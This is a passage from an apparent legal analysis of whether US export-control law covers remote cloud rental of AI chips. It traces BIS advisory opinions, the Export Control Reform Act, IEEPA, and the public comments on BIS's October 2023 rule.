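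BIS also said that a provider is exporting if it sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR. It said that non-public manuals, instructions and consulting are subject to the EAR if they teach the customer how to use the computing capacity, but that advice on running a job would usually need no license.

In Question 3, the applicant asked whether the provider becomes an exporter when a customer abroad downloads its results, since that data does leave the United States. The EAR defined an exporter as a person in the United States with the authority of a "principal party in interest" to control the sending of items out of the country. The principal party in interest is whoever gets the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits most from exporting its own results, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent.

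BIS added that a customer outside the United States could not be the exporter either, because the definition requires a person inside the country. So when the Shanghai company downloads its model from Virginia, it sends the file abroad, but nobody fits the definition of an exporter.

Lawyers nonetheless read the opinion as placing the burden of compliance on customers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) wrote that the cloud user is generally responsible. In 2011, another firm, Nixon Peabody, described a case in which an American company stores controlled technical data with an American provider and someone in India downloads it. The firm expected the government to pursue the American customer. Holding the customer responsible works less well when the customer is in Shanghai than when it is in the United States. For ordinary AI models the problem was mostly theoretical, because exporting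 them rarely required a license.

### Who the customer is and what it does

Question 2 was about section 744.6, which restricts what Americans may do even when they export nothing. It has a different statutory basis from the export rules. In 2009 the section required US persons to get a license before performing "any contract, service, or employment" that they knew would directly assist missile work in or by a country in group D:4, which includes China. A similar rule covered chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world.

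BIS held that these restrictions applied to cloud computing. An American provider that knew its customer was designing missiles in China would have needed a license to rent it even a single server. A Malaysian operator would not have needed a license under this section, because it is not a US person.

The restrictions applied only if the provider knew about the weapons work. A provider that could not see what its customers were running, as the applicant could not, would seldom know, even under BIS's broad definition of knowledge. In any case, training a commercial language model was not one of the restricted activities.

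Finally, the applicant asked whether a provider had to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS said no, because the service was not subject to the EAR. The missile rule depended on where the work took place or which country it was for, so a provider that knew its customer was working on missiles had to consider the customer's location. But BIS noted that the rule did not cover nationals of D:4 countries who were living elsewhere.

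The Virginia provider therefore had no general duty under the EAR to find out who was renting its chips. BIS closed the opinion by warning that the Treasury Department might require a license for services to certain people or places, which could have given the provider another reason to ask.

### When BIS limited who could log in to a computer

The fourth question was about a rule that did restrict remote access. A license exception allows an exporter who meets certain conditions to ship an item that would otherwise need a license. License Exception APP covered high-performance computers and was named after adjusted peak performance, BIS's measure of a computer's speed at the time.

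The exception divided most of the world into two groups, which a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2011) describes. Tier 1 contained allies and countries that posed no national security, nuclear or missile threat. Tier 3 contained the others, except countries BIS listed as supporters of terrorism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Computers (APP)*, as it stood in April 2006, exporters could use the exception to send computers of any speed to Tier 1 countries, such as Malaysia, but could not use it to send any computer to Tier 3 countries, such as China.

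One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access the computers "either physically or computationally." If an Iranian customer logged in to such a computer in Kuala Lumpur, that would break the condition even though the computer had not moved. Some commercial buyers only had to deny these nationals "user-accessible programmability." Presumably an Iranian traveler could then book a flight through an airline's computer but not write programs for it.

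BIS used similar conditions elsewhere. In March 2002 it allowed exporters to send faster computers abroad for chemical weapons inspections, but barred nationals of seven countries from physical or computational access to them (Federal Register, 2002). Exporters applying for licenses for high-performance computers also had to submit security plans, and BIS could ask for an addendum for each site whose users had full remote computational access. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still showed a requirement for security safeguards.

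The condition in License Exception APP would not have stopped the Shanghai company, because China was not one of the countries it listed. But it shows that BIS could restrict remote use of a computer without calling that use an export. BIS let the exporter ship the machine on the condition that the machine's owner kept certain people from logging in.

The applicant argued that this could not work in a cloud. Some of the computers in a pool might have been exported under the exception, but the software sent each job to whatever machines were free, so nobody could tell whether a particular user had used one of them.

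BIS agreed only in part. It said the access limits still applied to a computer exported under the exception, even if its owner used it to provide a service that was not itself subject to the EAR. But BIS said it had meant the limits for individual systems where the owner could identify who had access. They did not apply when a customer might use several systems at once and no one could tell which ones.

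Suppose a provider in Kuala Lumpur had a pool of 500 servers in 2009, of which 100 had arrived under the exception. If it could not control where a job ran, it could keep an Iranian customer off those 100 only by keeping the customer off all 500. The condition would then have restricted 400 servers it was never meant to cover, a result BIS called impractical. BIS could have told the provider to put the 100 servers in a separate pool or keep a record of where each job ran. It did not discuss either option and seems to have accepted the applicant's account of what was technically possible.

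That account does not describe AI clusters well. For a large training run, the provider normally assigns specific servers to a customer and knows which ones they are. If BIS had attached a condition like the old one to the Malaysian operator's H100s, the operator would have had to enforce it under BIS's 2009 reasoning, at least for a dedicated cluster. But BIS had attached no such condition, and by then the old one no longer existed.

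The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the condition on June 28, 2010. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based Upon a Systematic Review* (2010) gave two reasons. The condition referred to a supplement that BIS had removed in 2006, and it was no longer necessary to restrict physical access to the rooms where computers stood "in a distributed computing environment."

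The second reason explains only half of what BIS deleted. When users can be anywhere, physical access to the computer matters less, but control over who can log in matters more. BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the limit on computational access, though it may have thought its 2009 opinion had left that limit with little practical effect. BIS kept the rest of the paragraph, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still prohibited the release of eligible technology and source code to nationals of the listed countries.

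### Foreign administrators and software in the cloud

Customers store controlled technology on cloud providers' servers, and some of the administrators who look after those servers are foreign nationals. On January 11, 2011, BIS answered the question of whether a provider makes a deemed export when one of these administrators, in the United States, sees a customer's files.

BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is not an "exporter" and so would not be making a "deemed export" when an administrator monitored or screened the customer's technology. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) quotes this reasoning and objects that it gets the concept backwards. In a deemed export nobody sends anything abroad, so showing that the provider is not an exporter in the ordinary sense proves little.

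The objection is a good one, because BIS had taken a conclusion about who was exporting a customer's results and applied it to the different question of whether someone had revealed technology. The 2016 rule later supplied a better argument for many of these cases, since technology is not released to an administrator who could open a file but never does. That argument does not cover an administrator who reads the drawings.

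DeButts, a lawyer who summarized all three opinions, wrote that the 2011 opinion covered only what customers put on the servers. A provider that showed its foreign staff other controlled technology might still need a license.

The third opinion is closer to the case of remote access to chips. In September 2014 a company asked BIS about a "cloud-based storefront," where customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. It asked whether the 2009 reasoning applied, and whether certain foreign governments could use encryption software through the storefront if an exporter would have needed a license to send it to them.

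In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 13, 2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server, the program processes it there, and the results go back. BIS added that technology might still be exported in such a case. But without an export of software, it saw no basis for requiring a license, even when the user was a government that would have needed one to receive the program.

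BIS then considered servers abroad. Another license exception allowed a company to export some of this encryption software to a non-government business in most countries, and that business could use it to set up a storefront. BIS said that no reexport would take place if foreign governments used the program there.

That case closely resembles the Malaysian rental. A controlled item goes lawfully to an operator abroad, and the operator gives access to someone who could not have received the item without a license. BIS was writing about software and did not address in-country transfers. Still, it had considered a case where remote use gave a restricted user the benefit of a controlled item, and concluded that no license was necessary.

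### How much weight the opinions carry

An advisory opinion is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) interpretation of its own regulations and does not amend them. Under section 748.3 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), anyone can write to BIS to ask what a provision means or whether a transaction needs a license. The answer does not bind BIS to issue a license later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) describes advisory opinions as "official guidance" on how BIS interprets the EAR. Under the same rule, nobody may rely on an opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS added this restriction because companies were treating its letters as proof that their products fell under the Commerce Department and not, for example, under the State Department's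 arms rules. The 2009 opinion was largely about what is subject to the EAR, but it reached a different kind of conclusion, that a service was outside the EAR, so the restriction would seem to undermine it only if read broadly.

DeButts called the three opinions "an effective safe harbor" for cloud providers, which fairly describes the practical position, although no regulation created a safe harbor. Each letter answered one applicant on its own facts. BIS could change its interpretation, and a court could reject it. But BIS publishes opinions that it thinks may be of general interest, and its *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in May 2026. BIS would have struggled to penalize a provider for following a published interpretation that it had never withdrawn, at least if the facts were similar.

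How closely an AI cluster resembles the service BIS considered in 2009 is debatable. At the time, BIS controlled computers with an adjusted peak performance above 0.75 weighted teraflops (a unit based on trillions of 64-bit operations per second), and it raised the limit to 1.5 in June 2011. A single H100 scores at least 10 on the same measure. BIS did not consider a customer with exclusive use of 1,000 such chips, and controls aimed specifically at AI chips came more than a decade later.

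The change of scale gave BIS good reason to reconsider treating rented computing power as a service. But it did not make that treatment wrong, because BIS's reasoning never depended on the computers being small.

### Whether using a chip is as good as having it

The obvious objection to BIS's position is that it ignores what the customer gets. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* raised this objection to the 2014 opinion with the example of Adobe Photoshop. Someone who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would use a copy on their own hard drive, apart from a slight delay if the connection is poor. The blog called BIS's view "literalist" because, under that view, software is exported only when a disk or signal carrying the code crosses a border.

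The objection is stronger for AI chips, because a customer can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns. If that model could help design a weapon, it makes little difference to the United States whether the chips were in Shanghai or Virginia.

The EAR define an export by what someone sends, and BIS cannot enforce a definition it has not written. A test based on the benefit to the customer would also be hard to limit. Suppose a Virginia provider used its own engineers to train a model on 1,000 H100s, then sold the finished file to a Shanghai company. The customer would have got what it wanted from the chips, but it would be strange to say that the provider had exported them. The same test might cover an engineering firm that ran a simulation for a foreign client and emailed the answer.

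Unlike a renter, a buyer can also resell the chips, take them apart, move them to a military laboratory, or keep running them after relations with the seller break down. These differences matter to export control, but they matter less to a customer that needs the chips for three months to train a model it will keep.

The textual reply would be more convincing if BIS had read the text as strictly on question 4. The condition in License Exception APP barred certain nationals from computational access to the computers, with no exception for pooled systems. BIS read in an exception because the condition was impractical without one. Its strict reading and its loose one therefore both favored cloud providers. In 2010, Burns praised the agency's effort to accommodate cloud technology, "at least from the perspective of the cloud provider."

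Even so, BIS probably read its existing rules correctly in its answer to question 1. The functional objection is a better argument for changing those rules. In a July 2011 report for the Brookings Institution, Villasenor described an "inherent tension" between export rules built around movement and a technology designed so that nobody needs to track movement. The report called for adapting the regulations to the cloud while protecting national security.

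### Arms rules and sanctions

Other US rules explicitly cover services. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations require State Department approval for a "defense service," which includes helping a foreign person design, produce, repair or use a defense article. An American who goes abroad to help a foreign air force maintain its fighter aircraft may need approval even if they bring no equipment and share no technical data.

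These rules would not cover the Shanghai company's rental. An H100 is not a defense article, and training a commercial language model does not ordinarily involve one. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a foreign weapons maker that rents the same chips to design a missile. The provider is arguably assisting the design, but it supplies general-purpose computing and no expertise, much as a power company supplies electricity. The law firm Nixon Peabody noted in 2011 that the State Department had issued no formal guidance on cloud computing. The firm expected the department to focus on whether foreigners could access technical data that customers had uploaded.

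Treasury sanctions depend mainly on who receives the service. The rules on Iran prohibit Americans from supplying goods, technology or services to that country unless an exemption or license applies. If the Virginia provider rented its chips to a company in Tehran, it would generally break those rules even though it shipped nothing. Export Law Blog complained that the 2014 opinion did not mention this and might lead a reader to conclude that offering the same program to users in Iran was legal.

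Treasury had no comparable embargo on China. Its restrictions could still prohibit a rental if the customer, or an owner of at least half the company, was on its list of blocked persons. The Shanghai company in the example is an ordinary business with no such owner, so the Virginia provider could lawfully rent to it. Renting the same chips to a similar company in Tehran would usually have been illegal.

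These comparisons support BIS's reading of its own regulations. When US agencies wanted to control a service, they generally said so, as BIS did in section 744.6. The EAR's definition of an export does not mention services. Whether BIS could have added them depended on what Congress had authorized it to regulate.

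## How far the Export Control Reform Act reaches services

BIS could probably have restricted much of the trade in rented chips without new legislation, but its legal authority was stronger over chips exported to a country like Malaysia than over chips in a Virginia data center. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets BIS control a chip after it has been exported, including changes in who uses it and what for. The act gives BIS much less power over an American company that sells computing time on a chip that never left the country.

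BIS issued its 2009 opinion nine years before Congress passed ECRA. At the time, the EAR were based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had lapsed. Presidents kept its controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress repealed most of the 1979 act when it passed ECRA, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. The regulations stayed in force under the new statute.

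### What Congress wrote

Section 4801 of the U.S. Code defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology," so a service is not an item. An export "includes" the "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" and the release of related technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The definition of a reexport covers shipments between foreign countries and releases abroad. An in-country transfer "means" a change in an item's "end-use or end user" within a single foreign country.

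BIS's definitions closely follow those in the Act, but the Act's wording may let BIS go further. The Act says that "export" "includes" two kinds of event, and lawyers generally read "includes" as introducing examples and "means" as introducing a complete definition. On that reading, BIS can treat some other events as exports. It already does so in its clause on spacecraft, under which the sale of a satellite in orbit can be an export.

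Section 4812, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, directs the president to control two things. One is the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons." The other is "the activities of United States persons, wherever located, relating to specific" weapons, projects and organizations:

- nuclear explosive devices
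- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons
- maritime nuclear projects abroad
- "foreign military, security, or intelligence services"

In the last entry, "services" means organizations such as armies and spy agencies, not work that one business does for another. Congress added the word "security" in December 2022, which presumably extended the entry to police forces and similar bodies.

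Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists what the Secretary of Commerce, who acts for the president and oversees BIS, can do with these powers. The Secretary keeps a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and restricts the movement of controlled items to them. The Secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions that bind both Americans and foreigners, and demand information. A final catch-all provision allows the Secretary to "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter," unless another law prohibits it.

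A later part of the same section does mention services in the commercial sense. It requires Americans to get a license for activities that "may support" the design, production or use of the listed weapons, plants and nuclear projects, or for "the performance of services relating to" them. This provision doesn't mention the military, security and intelligence organizations that appear in section 4812.

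### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, BIS can control only the movement of items, changes in their use abroad, and a short list of activities by Americans. Congress evidently knew that Americans could help a foreign military without exporting anything, because it wrote a separate power to cover such help. It limited that power to "specific" activities, a word that also appears in the act's codified statement of policy, and mentioned services only in connection with certain weapons and projects. Training a commercial language model is not among those activities or services. If BIS could regulate any service that used a controlled chip, Congress would have had little reason to list them.

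Any authority to control cloud computing has to come from a part of the act other than the lists, because an agency needs authority from Congress for everything it does and the lists don't mention cloud computing. The lists could be read as a minimum, since section 4812 provides that the president "shall control" the listed activities, and a duty to control some activities does not forbid controlling others. But that reading would not by itself authorize controls on unlisted activities.

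### The broad reading

The Act's catch-all provision looks like the easiest place to find authority over remote cloud access. BIS could argue that banning shipments of H100s to Shanghai accomplishes little if a company there can rent the same chips remotely, so controlling the rental is "necessary" to carry out the Act.

But many activities undermine the chip controls in this sense. When American researchers publish a more efficient way to train models, for example, a Chinese company can do more with the chips it has. If undermining the controls were enough to bring an activity within the catch-all, the act's other grants of power would hardly matter. The catch-all makes more sense as support for powers that Congress gave elsewhere. For instance, BIS could use it to require a Malaysian operator to keep records of its tenants, so that BIS could check whether exported chips were still being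 used as approved.

Another argument relies on section 4812(c), in which Congress told the president to control exports, reexports and transfers "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction," such as a purchase order or joint venture. This prevents a company from avoiding a license by calling a sale a partnership. It does not let BIS control the remote rental of chips in Virginia, because the provision applies only if there is an export, reexport or transfer.

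The better argument is that power over items includes some power over how people use them. The Act's text supports this, since it treats a change in end use as an in-country transfer, lets the Secretary list dangerous end uses, and allows a license to restrict what the recipient does with the item. BIS can therefore require a license to deliver chips to a data center that will rent them to Chinese companies, or to start using delivered chips for that purpose, without calling the rental an export.

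Even someone who reads the act narrowly should accept most of this, since BIS would still be regulating a delivery or a change of use abroad. They could still dispute whether a particular rental changes the use or the user. ECRA defines neither "end-use" nor "end user," so BIS can define them. In 2023, for instance, it could have written a rule that treated a tenant with exclusive use of more than 500 chips as the end user of those chips. That would have settled the argument about dedicated clusters for future leases without changing the statute.

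### Malaysia without American staff

Suppose the Malaysian operator has no American owners, employees or offices. The power over activities covers only United States persons, so it would not apply to the operator even if the operator rented its chips to a Chinese missile designer. The power over items would apply as long as the chips are under US jurisdiction, because Congress included transfers "by foreign persons."

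When the operator ordered its 1,000 H100s, BIS could have required the seller to get a license if the seller knew that the operator planned to rent them to the Shanghai company. If the operator had instead bought the chips for Malaysian banks and changed its plans a year later, BIS could have required the operator to get a license for the change. BIS wrote no such rule until November 2026, when it adopted section 744.24.

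BIS's power over transfers depends on a change, so its case is weaker against an operator that was already serving the Shanghai company before a new rule took effect and continues to do so. BIS could still make it harder for that operator to buy more chips.

For export controls, ECRA defines a United States person as an American citizen, national, permanent resident or one of certain refugees, an organization formed under US law, or "any person in the United States." A subsidiary that an American provider incorporates in Malaysia is none of these, even if the provider owns all of it. By contrast, the part of ECRA on foreign boycotts includes foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls in fact.

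The law would cover, as individuals, the subsidiary's American employees and any staff in Virginia who ran its network. A listed weapons project could therefore create legal problems for an American engineer in Kuala Lumpur but not for a Malaysian colleague in the same office.

### Virginia

The power over items gives BIS almost no control over H100s in Virginia. The chips were shipped from Taiwan to the United States, which is neither an export nor a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another). BIS therefore had no license in which it could set conditions on remote customers. A change of user inside the United States is not an in-country transfer either.

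BIS could try to use the word "includes" to justify a clause for computers modeled on the one for spacecraft. The clause would treat giving a foreign company control of a large cluster as an export. Its best target would be the four-year lease of a whole cluster.

A court might well reject this. Both of the statute's examples involve a foreign country or person receiving the item itself or knowledge about it, and a tenant of the Virginia cluster receives neither. BIS would have to interpret "export" much more broadly to cover a shared cloud account.

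The remaining power is over the activities of United States persons. The Virginia provider is clearly one, and so is a Chinese cloud company that runs a data center in Virginia, because the definition covers any person in the country. But the power covers only activities that relate to something on the list.

### Section 744.6 and ordinary AI training

BIS uses its power over activities mainly through section 744.6, the rule on assisting weapons work discussed in the 2009 opinion. In January 2021, BIS rewrote the section to cover any "support" for the listed end uses and end users, including a contract or service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" them. It also added military intelligence in China and several other countries to the list.

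Renting out a chip is a service, so this provision covers the Virginia provider if its customer is designing a missile or working for Chinese military intelligence. Two tests exclude ordinary commercial AI training.

The end-use test depends on what the customer is doing, regardless of how many chips it rents. If the Shanghai company is training a language model to answer questions from online shoppers, it is not designing a weapon or working for an intelligence agency, so an American provider could rent it 100,000 H100s for this purpose without falling under section 744.6.

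The knowledge test depends on what the provider knows. Suppose the Shanghai company releases its model to the public, and a military intelligence unit adapts it a year later to sort intercepted messages. The provider's service benefited a restricted user, but when the provider rented out the chips, it knew only that a capable language model can serve many purposes, including military ones. That general possibility falls well short of the high probability that would count as knowledge. The provider would have had knowledge if the company had told it about a contract with the intelligence unit, or if it had seen evidence of one and chosen not to ask.

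BIS could have widened its controls on support for foreign security organizations without amending ECRA. Section 4812 covers activities relating to foreign military, security or intelligence services in general, while section 744.6 covered only military intelligence. In July 2024, BIS proposed wider restrictions on American support for such organizations. Such a rule could cover a provider that rents chips to a Chinese police agency for face recognition, but not one that rents them to a private company training a chatbot.

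BIS has already used a more ambitious route for a different activity. Under section 4813(e), the Secretary can inform Americans by regulation that they need a license for an activity involving the kinds of service or support described in the weapons provision. BIS used this power in October 2022 to restrict American help for advanced chip plants in China. Americans needed a license to supply or service equipment for those plants, even if the equipment was not subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that this work could support the weapons and military intelligence uses covered by section 744.6. It required a license even if a particular plant made chips only for phones and commercial servers.

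BIS could have made the same argument about computing power. In 2022 it said that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction, so it could have required American providers to get a license before renting more than a certain number of chips to any company headquartered in China. This is probably the best basis in ECRA for controlling the Virginia provider, because the statute expressly covers services that "may support" weapons work, and a numerical threshold would not depend on what the provider knew about the customer's project.

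The argument's weak point is that the rental is only indirectly connected to a weapon. The same is true of a chip plant, but BIS's reasoning about chip plants was already a stretch, and extending it to rentals would not make it stronger. If training any large model may support the design of a missile, so could selling engineering software or general-purpose office computers. A court might accept the argument for very large training runs and reject it for smaller ones.

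BIS would also have had a practical reason to hesitate. A rule based on the power over activities would apply to American companies but not to the Malaysian operator. The Shanghai company could then move its business from Virginia to Malaysia, where BIS could learn less under American law about what the company was doing.

### How legislators read the statute

Many members of Congress have assumed that BIS needs new authority. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would add a third power to section 4812, over "the remote access of items" by foreign persons, where the Secretary determines that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, said in the House debate that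 physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" it, which leaves more room for the broad reading. The law firm Baker McKenzie took a view similar to Lawler's, writing that the bill would "expressly expand" BIS's authority (*US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). These statements are decent evidence of how people understood ECRA, but a court would give them limited weight, because a later Congress cannot settle what an earlier one meant and a bill can remove doubt about a power that already exists. An earlier version reached the Senate in the previous Congress but did not become law (POPVOX, *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*). In June 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still listed the new bill as before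 the Senate Banking Committee. Lawler also proposed adding its text to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

### Why courts have settled little

The simplest reason is that BIS had not claimed the power to impose a general license requirement on ordinary cloud service. It treated that service as outside the EAR, so no provider had a reason to sue.

A provider that did want to sue would also have lacked the usual right to ask a court to set aside an agency's rule because it exceeds the statute or because the agency failed to justify it. Section 4821 removes that right by exempting the functions that BIS exercises under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The exemption also lets BIS issue a rule without first publishing a proposal and considering comments, although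 it often asks for comments anyway.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but the second kind rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List, which imposes special license requirements on foreign parties. BIS had cited forced labor, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow a listing for human rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. It held that such a challenge requires a clear violation of the statute, and that an arguable misreading is not enough.

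That standard would have helped BIS defend a rule on cloud computing. The narrow reading may be the better one, but ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS from regulating remote access, so a provider would have had trouble showing a clear violation. BIS might therefore have been able to keep a rule in force even if most judges would have read the statute differently in an ordinary case.

A provider could also break the rule and raise the issue in its defense. In a criminal case, the court would have to decide whether the law covered the rental rather than simply accept BIS's answer. But few companies would risk prosecution, or the loss of their access to advanced chips, to test the question. Companies that BIS accuses of civil violations usually settle.

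For forty years, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can treat the agency's view as informative and must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency.

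*Loper Bright* weakens the broad reading less in a suit like Esquel's than where a court has to interpret ECRA for itself, as in a prosecution. The Court based the decision largely on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections from which ECRA exempts BIS, so a company in Esquel's position must still show a clear violation. In a prosecution, BIS could no longer win by showing that ECRA is ambiguous and its interpretation is reasonable. It would have to show that its interpretation is the better one, and its best arguments would concern end uses, since Congress expressly told the Secretary to determine which end uses are a threat.

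*Loper Bright* also does not directly decide how much weight courts should give an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, such as BIS's 2009 opinion. The justices have not agreed on how far the decision should extend. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Gorsuch worried, in a case about the federal sentencing guidelines, that deferring to the Sentencing Commission's interpretation of them could leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, while his colleagues seemed less concerned.

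### The emergency powers act

The president had another statute that clearly reaches services, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It lets him regulate or prohibit the "use" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and "transactions involving" that property, once he has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. The person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction. Treasury relies on IEEPA for many of its sanctions.

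IEEPA fits the Virginia rental much better than ECRA does. The provider is in the United States, and the Shanghai company has an interest in the rental contract. The president could prohibit the provider from performing the contract even if no chip had moved and the customer had no connection to weapons.

The Malaysian case is harder because the operator is a foreign company outside the United States, so the government would have to argue that the chips themselves remain under US jurisdiction. It has long taken that position about American goods abroad, and the EAR relied on IEEPA for reexport controls before 2018. The president could also sanction the operator by prohibiting Americans from dealing with it, which would put pressure on the operator but not directly require it to get a license for each rental.

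The government had already used IEEPA for cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump issued an order under the act directing the Commerce Department to make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. He was responding to foreign hackers who rented American servers. The department relied on that order for its 2024 customer-identification proposal. BIS could not have banned renting AI chips to Chinese companies under IEEPA without a presidential order that covered such a ban.

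IEEPA does not allow the president to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or trade in "information or informational materials" such as films and publications, with some exceptions. Section 4813(b) of ECRA applies the same limits to controls on items. In September 2020, the Commerce Department used IEEPA to prohibit certain transactions with the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, including providing it with internet hosting. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, largely because they would have cut off the exchange of videos and messages that IEEPA protects.

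A ban on renting chips for AI training would have been easier to defend, since a training run is mostly calculation and does not carry messages between people. A broader ban on cloud services for Chinese companies would have raised the same problem as the TikTok restrictions, because many of those companies use rented servers to publish material. Providers could have challenged either ban under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas ECRA would have barred such a challenge.

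## The debate BIS opened in October 2023

BIS did not restrict cloud rental when it tightened the chip controls in October 2023, although it knew that rental could weaken them. A commenter on the 2022 controls, whom BIS did not name, had warned that Chinese companies could send supercomputing work to rented machines in other countries, possibly even the United States. The commenter pointed out that section 744.6 restricted Americans who helped advanced chip plants in China but had no similar provision for supercomputing, and asked BIS to clarify its intent in light of its 2009 and 2011 opinions on cloud services.

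The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering how to respond. It referred the commenter to a list of questions at the end of the rule's preamble, and neither withdrew nor confirmed the opinions.

### What BIS asked

Question 1 was about IaaS customers who develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern." A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" means that it has both civilian and military uses. BIS suggested that such a model might be one above a certain number of parameters (roughly, weights), amount of training computation or amount of training data. It asked for comments on:

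- what additional regulations or other requirements might be warranted
- whether IaaS providers could feasibly comply, and how they would identify a customer who was developing such a model
- what would address the security concern while changing providers' business processes as little as possible

Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS mentioned "know your customer" requirements, which would make providers establish who was renting from them.

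BIS did not ask whether using a chip over a network was an export, or whether it should become one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) noticed that BIS had expressed two different aims. In its reply to the commenter, BIS was worried about Chinese companies getting around the chip controls, but its concern in question 1 was anyone, in China or elsewhere, who trained a sufficiently powerful model.

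A rule written for one aim could easily miss the other. A rule meant to keep computing power from China would need to cover the Shanghai company's 1,000 H100s, even if the company trained only small models on them. A rule about the world's largest models would have little need to cover those chips, but it might cover a company in Paris that no one suspected of wrongdoing.

### Whether BIS had the power to restrict rental

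BSA (2023), a trade group for business-software companies whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, quoted all three advisory opinions and urged BIS to "reaffirm that it will maintain these legal precedents." Providers had good reason to ask whether BIS still held a position it had published nearly fifteen years earlier. But the opinions interpreted the existing regulations, and BIS was asking whether to write new ones. BSA seems to have accepted that BIS could do so, since it conceded that more controls might be justified where companies on the Entity List, or military end users, used advanced chips for military purposes.

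CSET thought that BIS would have to rely on its controls over US persons, because its other controls applied only to goods, software and technology. It said BIS could stop Americans either from giving anyone in China access to chips controlled under 3A090 and 4A090, or from giving listed companies and military end users access to any chip. The first option would have stretched ECRA's limited power over Americans' activities.

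Neither option would cover a foreign provider with no Americans involved in the sale. CSET concluded that the United States had "no ability to control services" from such a provider's data centers. CSET was right about the services but too pessimistic about the data centers, because BIS could have restricted the delivery of the chips. CSET was describing the EAR as they stood, which included no such restriction.

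*Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) made a third legal argument. SIIA, a trade association with more than 400 members in software and digital information, cited the 2009 opinion, under which the provider is not the exporter when a customer sends its own results abroad. SIIA concluded that the customer should have to submit any information BIS wanted, because the customer knows its own activities.

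The conclusion does not follow from the opinion, because who exports a file is a different question from who should report a large training run. The law often requires one party to report on another, as when banks report suspicious payments. SIIA was right that the customer knows most about its own model, but a customer in Shanghai has little reason to tell the US government about it, and BIS has few ways to compel it. Providers could ask customers to declare their plans and check the answers against the customers' bills.

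One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) answers in the 2023 preamble was more relevant to the legal status of rental than anything in question 1. Someone had argued that sending a machine out for repair should not count as an in-country transfer, because a repair shop is not an end user. BIS disagreed, saying that the shop uses the machine by repairing it and that even a company that stores an item is using it.

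This helps the argument that a tenant can be an end user. It also weakens the inference, drawn from the State Department's arms rules, that a temporary handover is not a transfer under the EAR, since BIS plainly thought it could be. But BIS made an exception for a technician who comes to the machine, provided the end user "maintained possession and control of the item at their facility." A cloud operator with a shared pool of chips keeps both possession and control. An operator that leases out a whole cluster for four years keeps possession but shares control with the tenant, so the argument over dedicated clusters remained open.

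The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to say that moving an item for repair or storage does not change its end use. It explicitly declined to comment on question 1, so its submission does not show what chipmakers thought about cloud access.

### Whether providers could tell what customers were building

SIIA objected mainly on practical grounds. It said that providers cannot see their customers' workloads, that customer content is encrypted, and that AI developers treat training data and methods as trade secrets. It argued that a rule requiring providers to describe a customer's model would therefore produce no useful information, and would drive customers to foreign competitors.

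Heim and Egan had answered much of this a month earlier. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, but both wrote in their own names. They agreed that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, and that some providers sell services designed to prevent them from seeing what customers run. But they argued that a provider can recognize a very large training run without seeing inside it.

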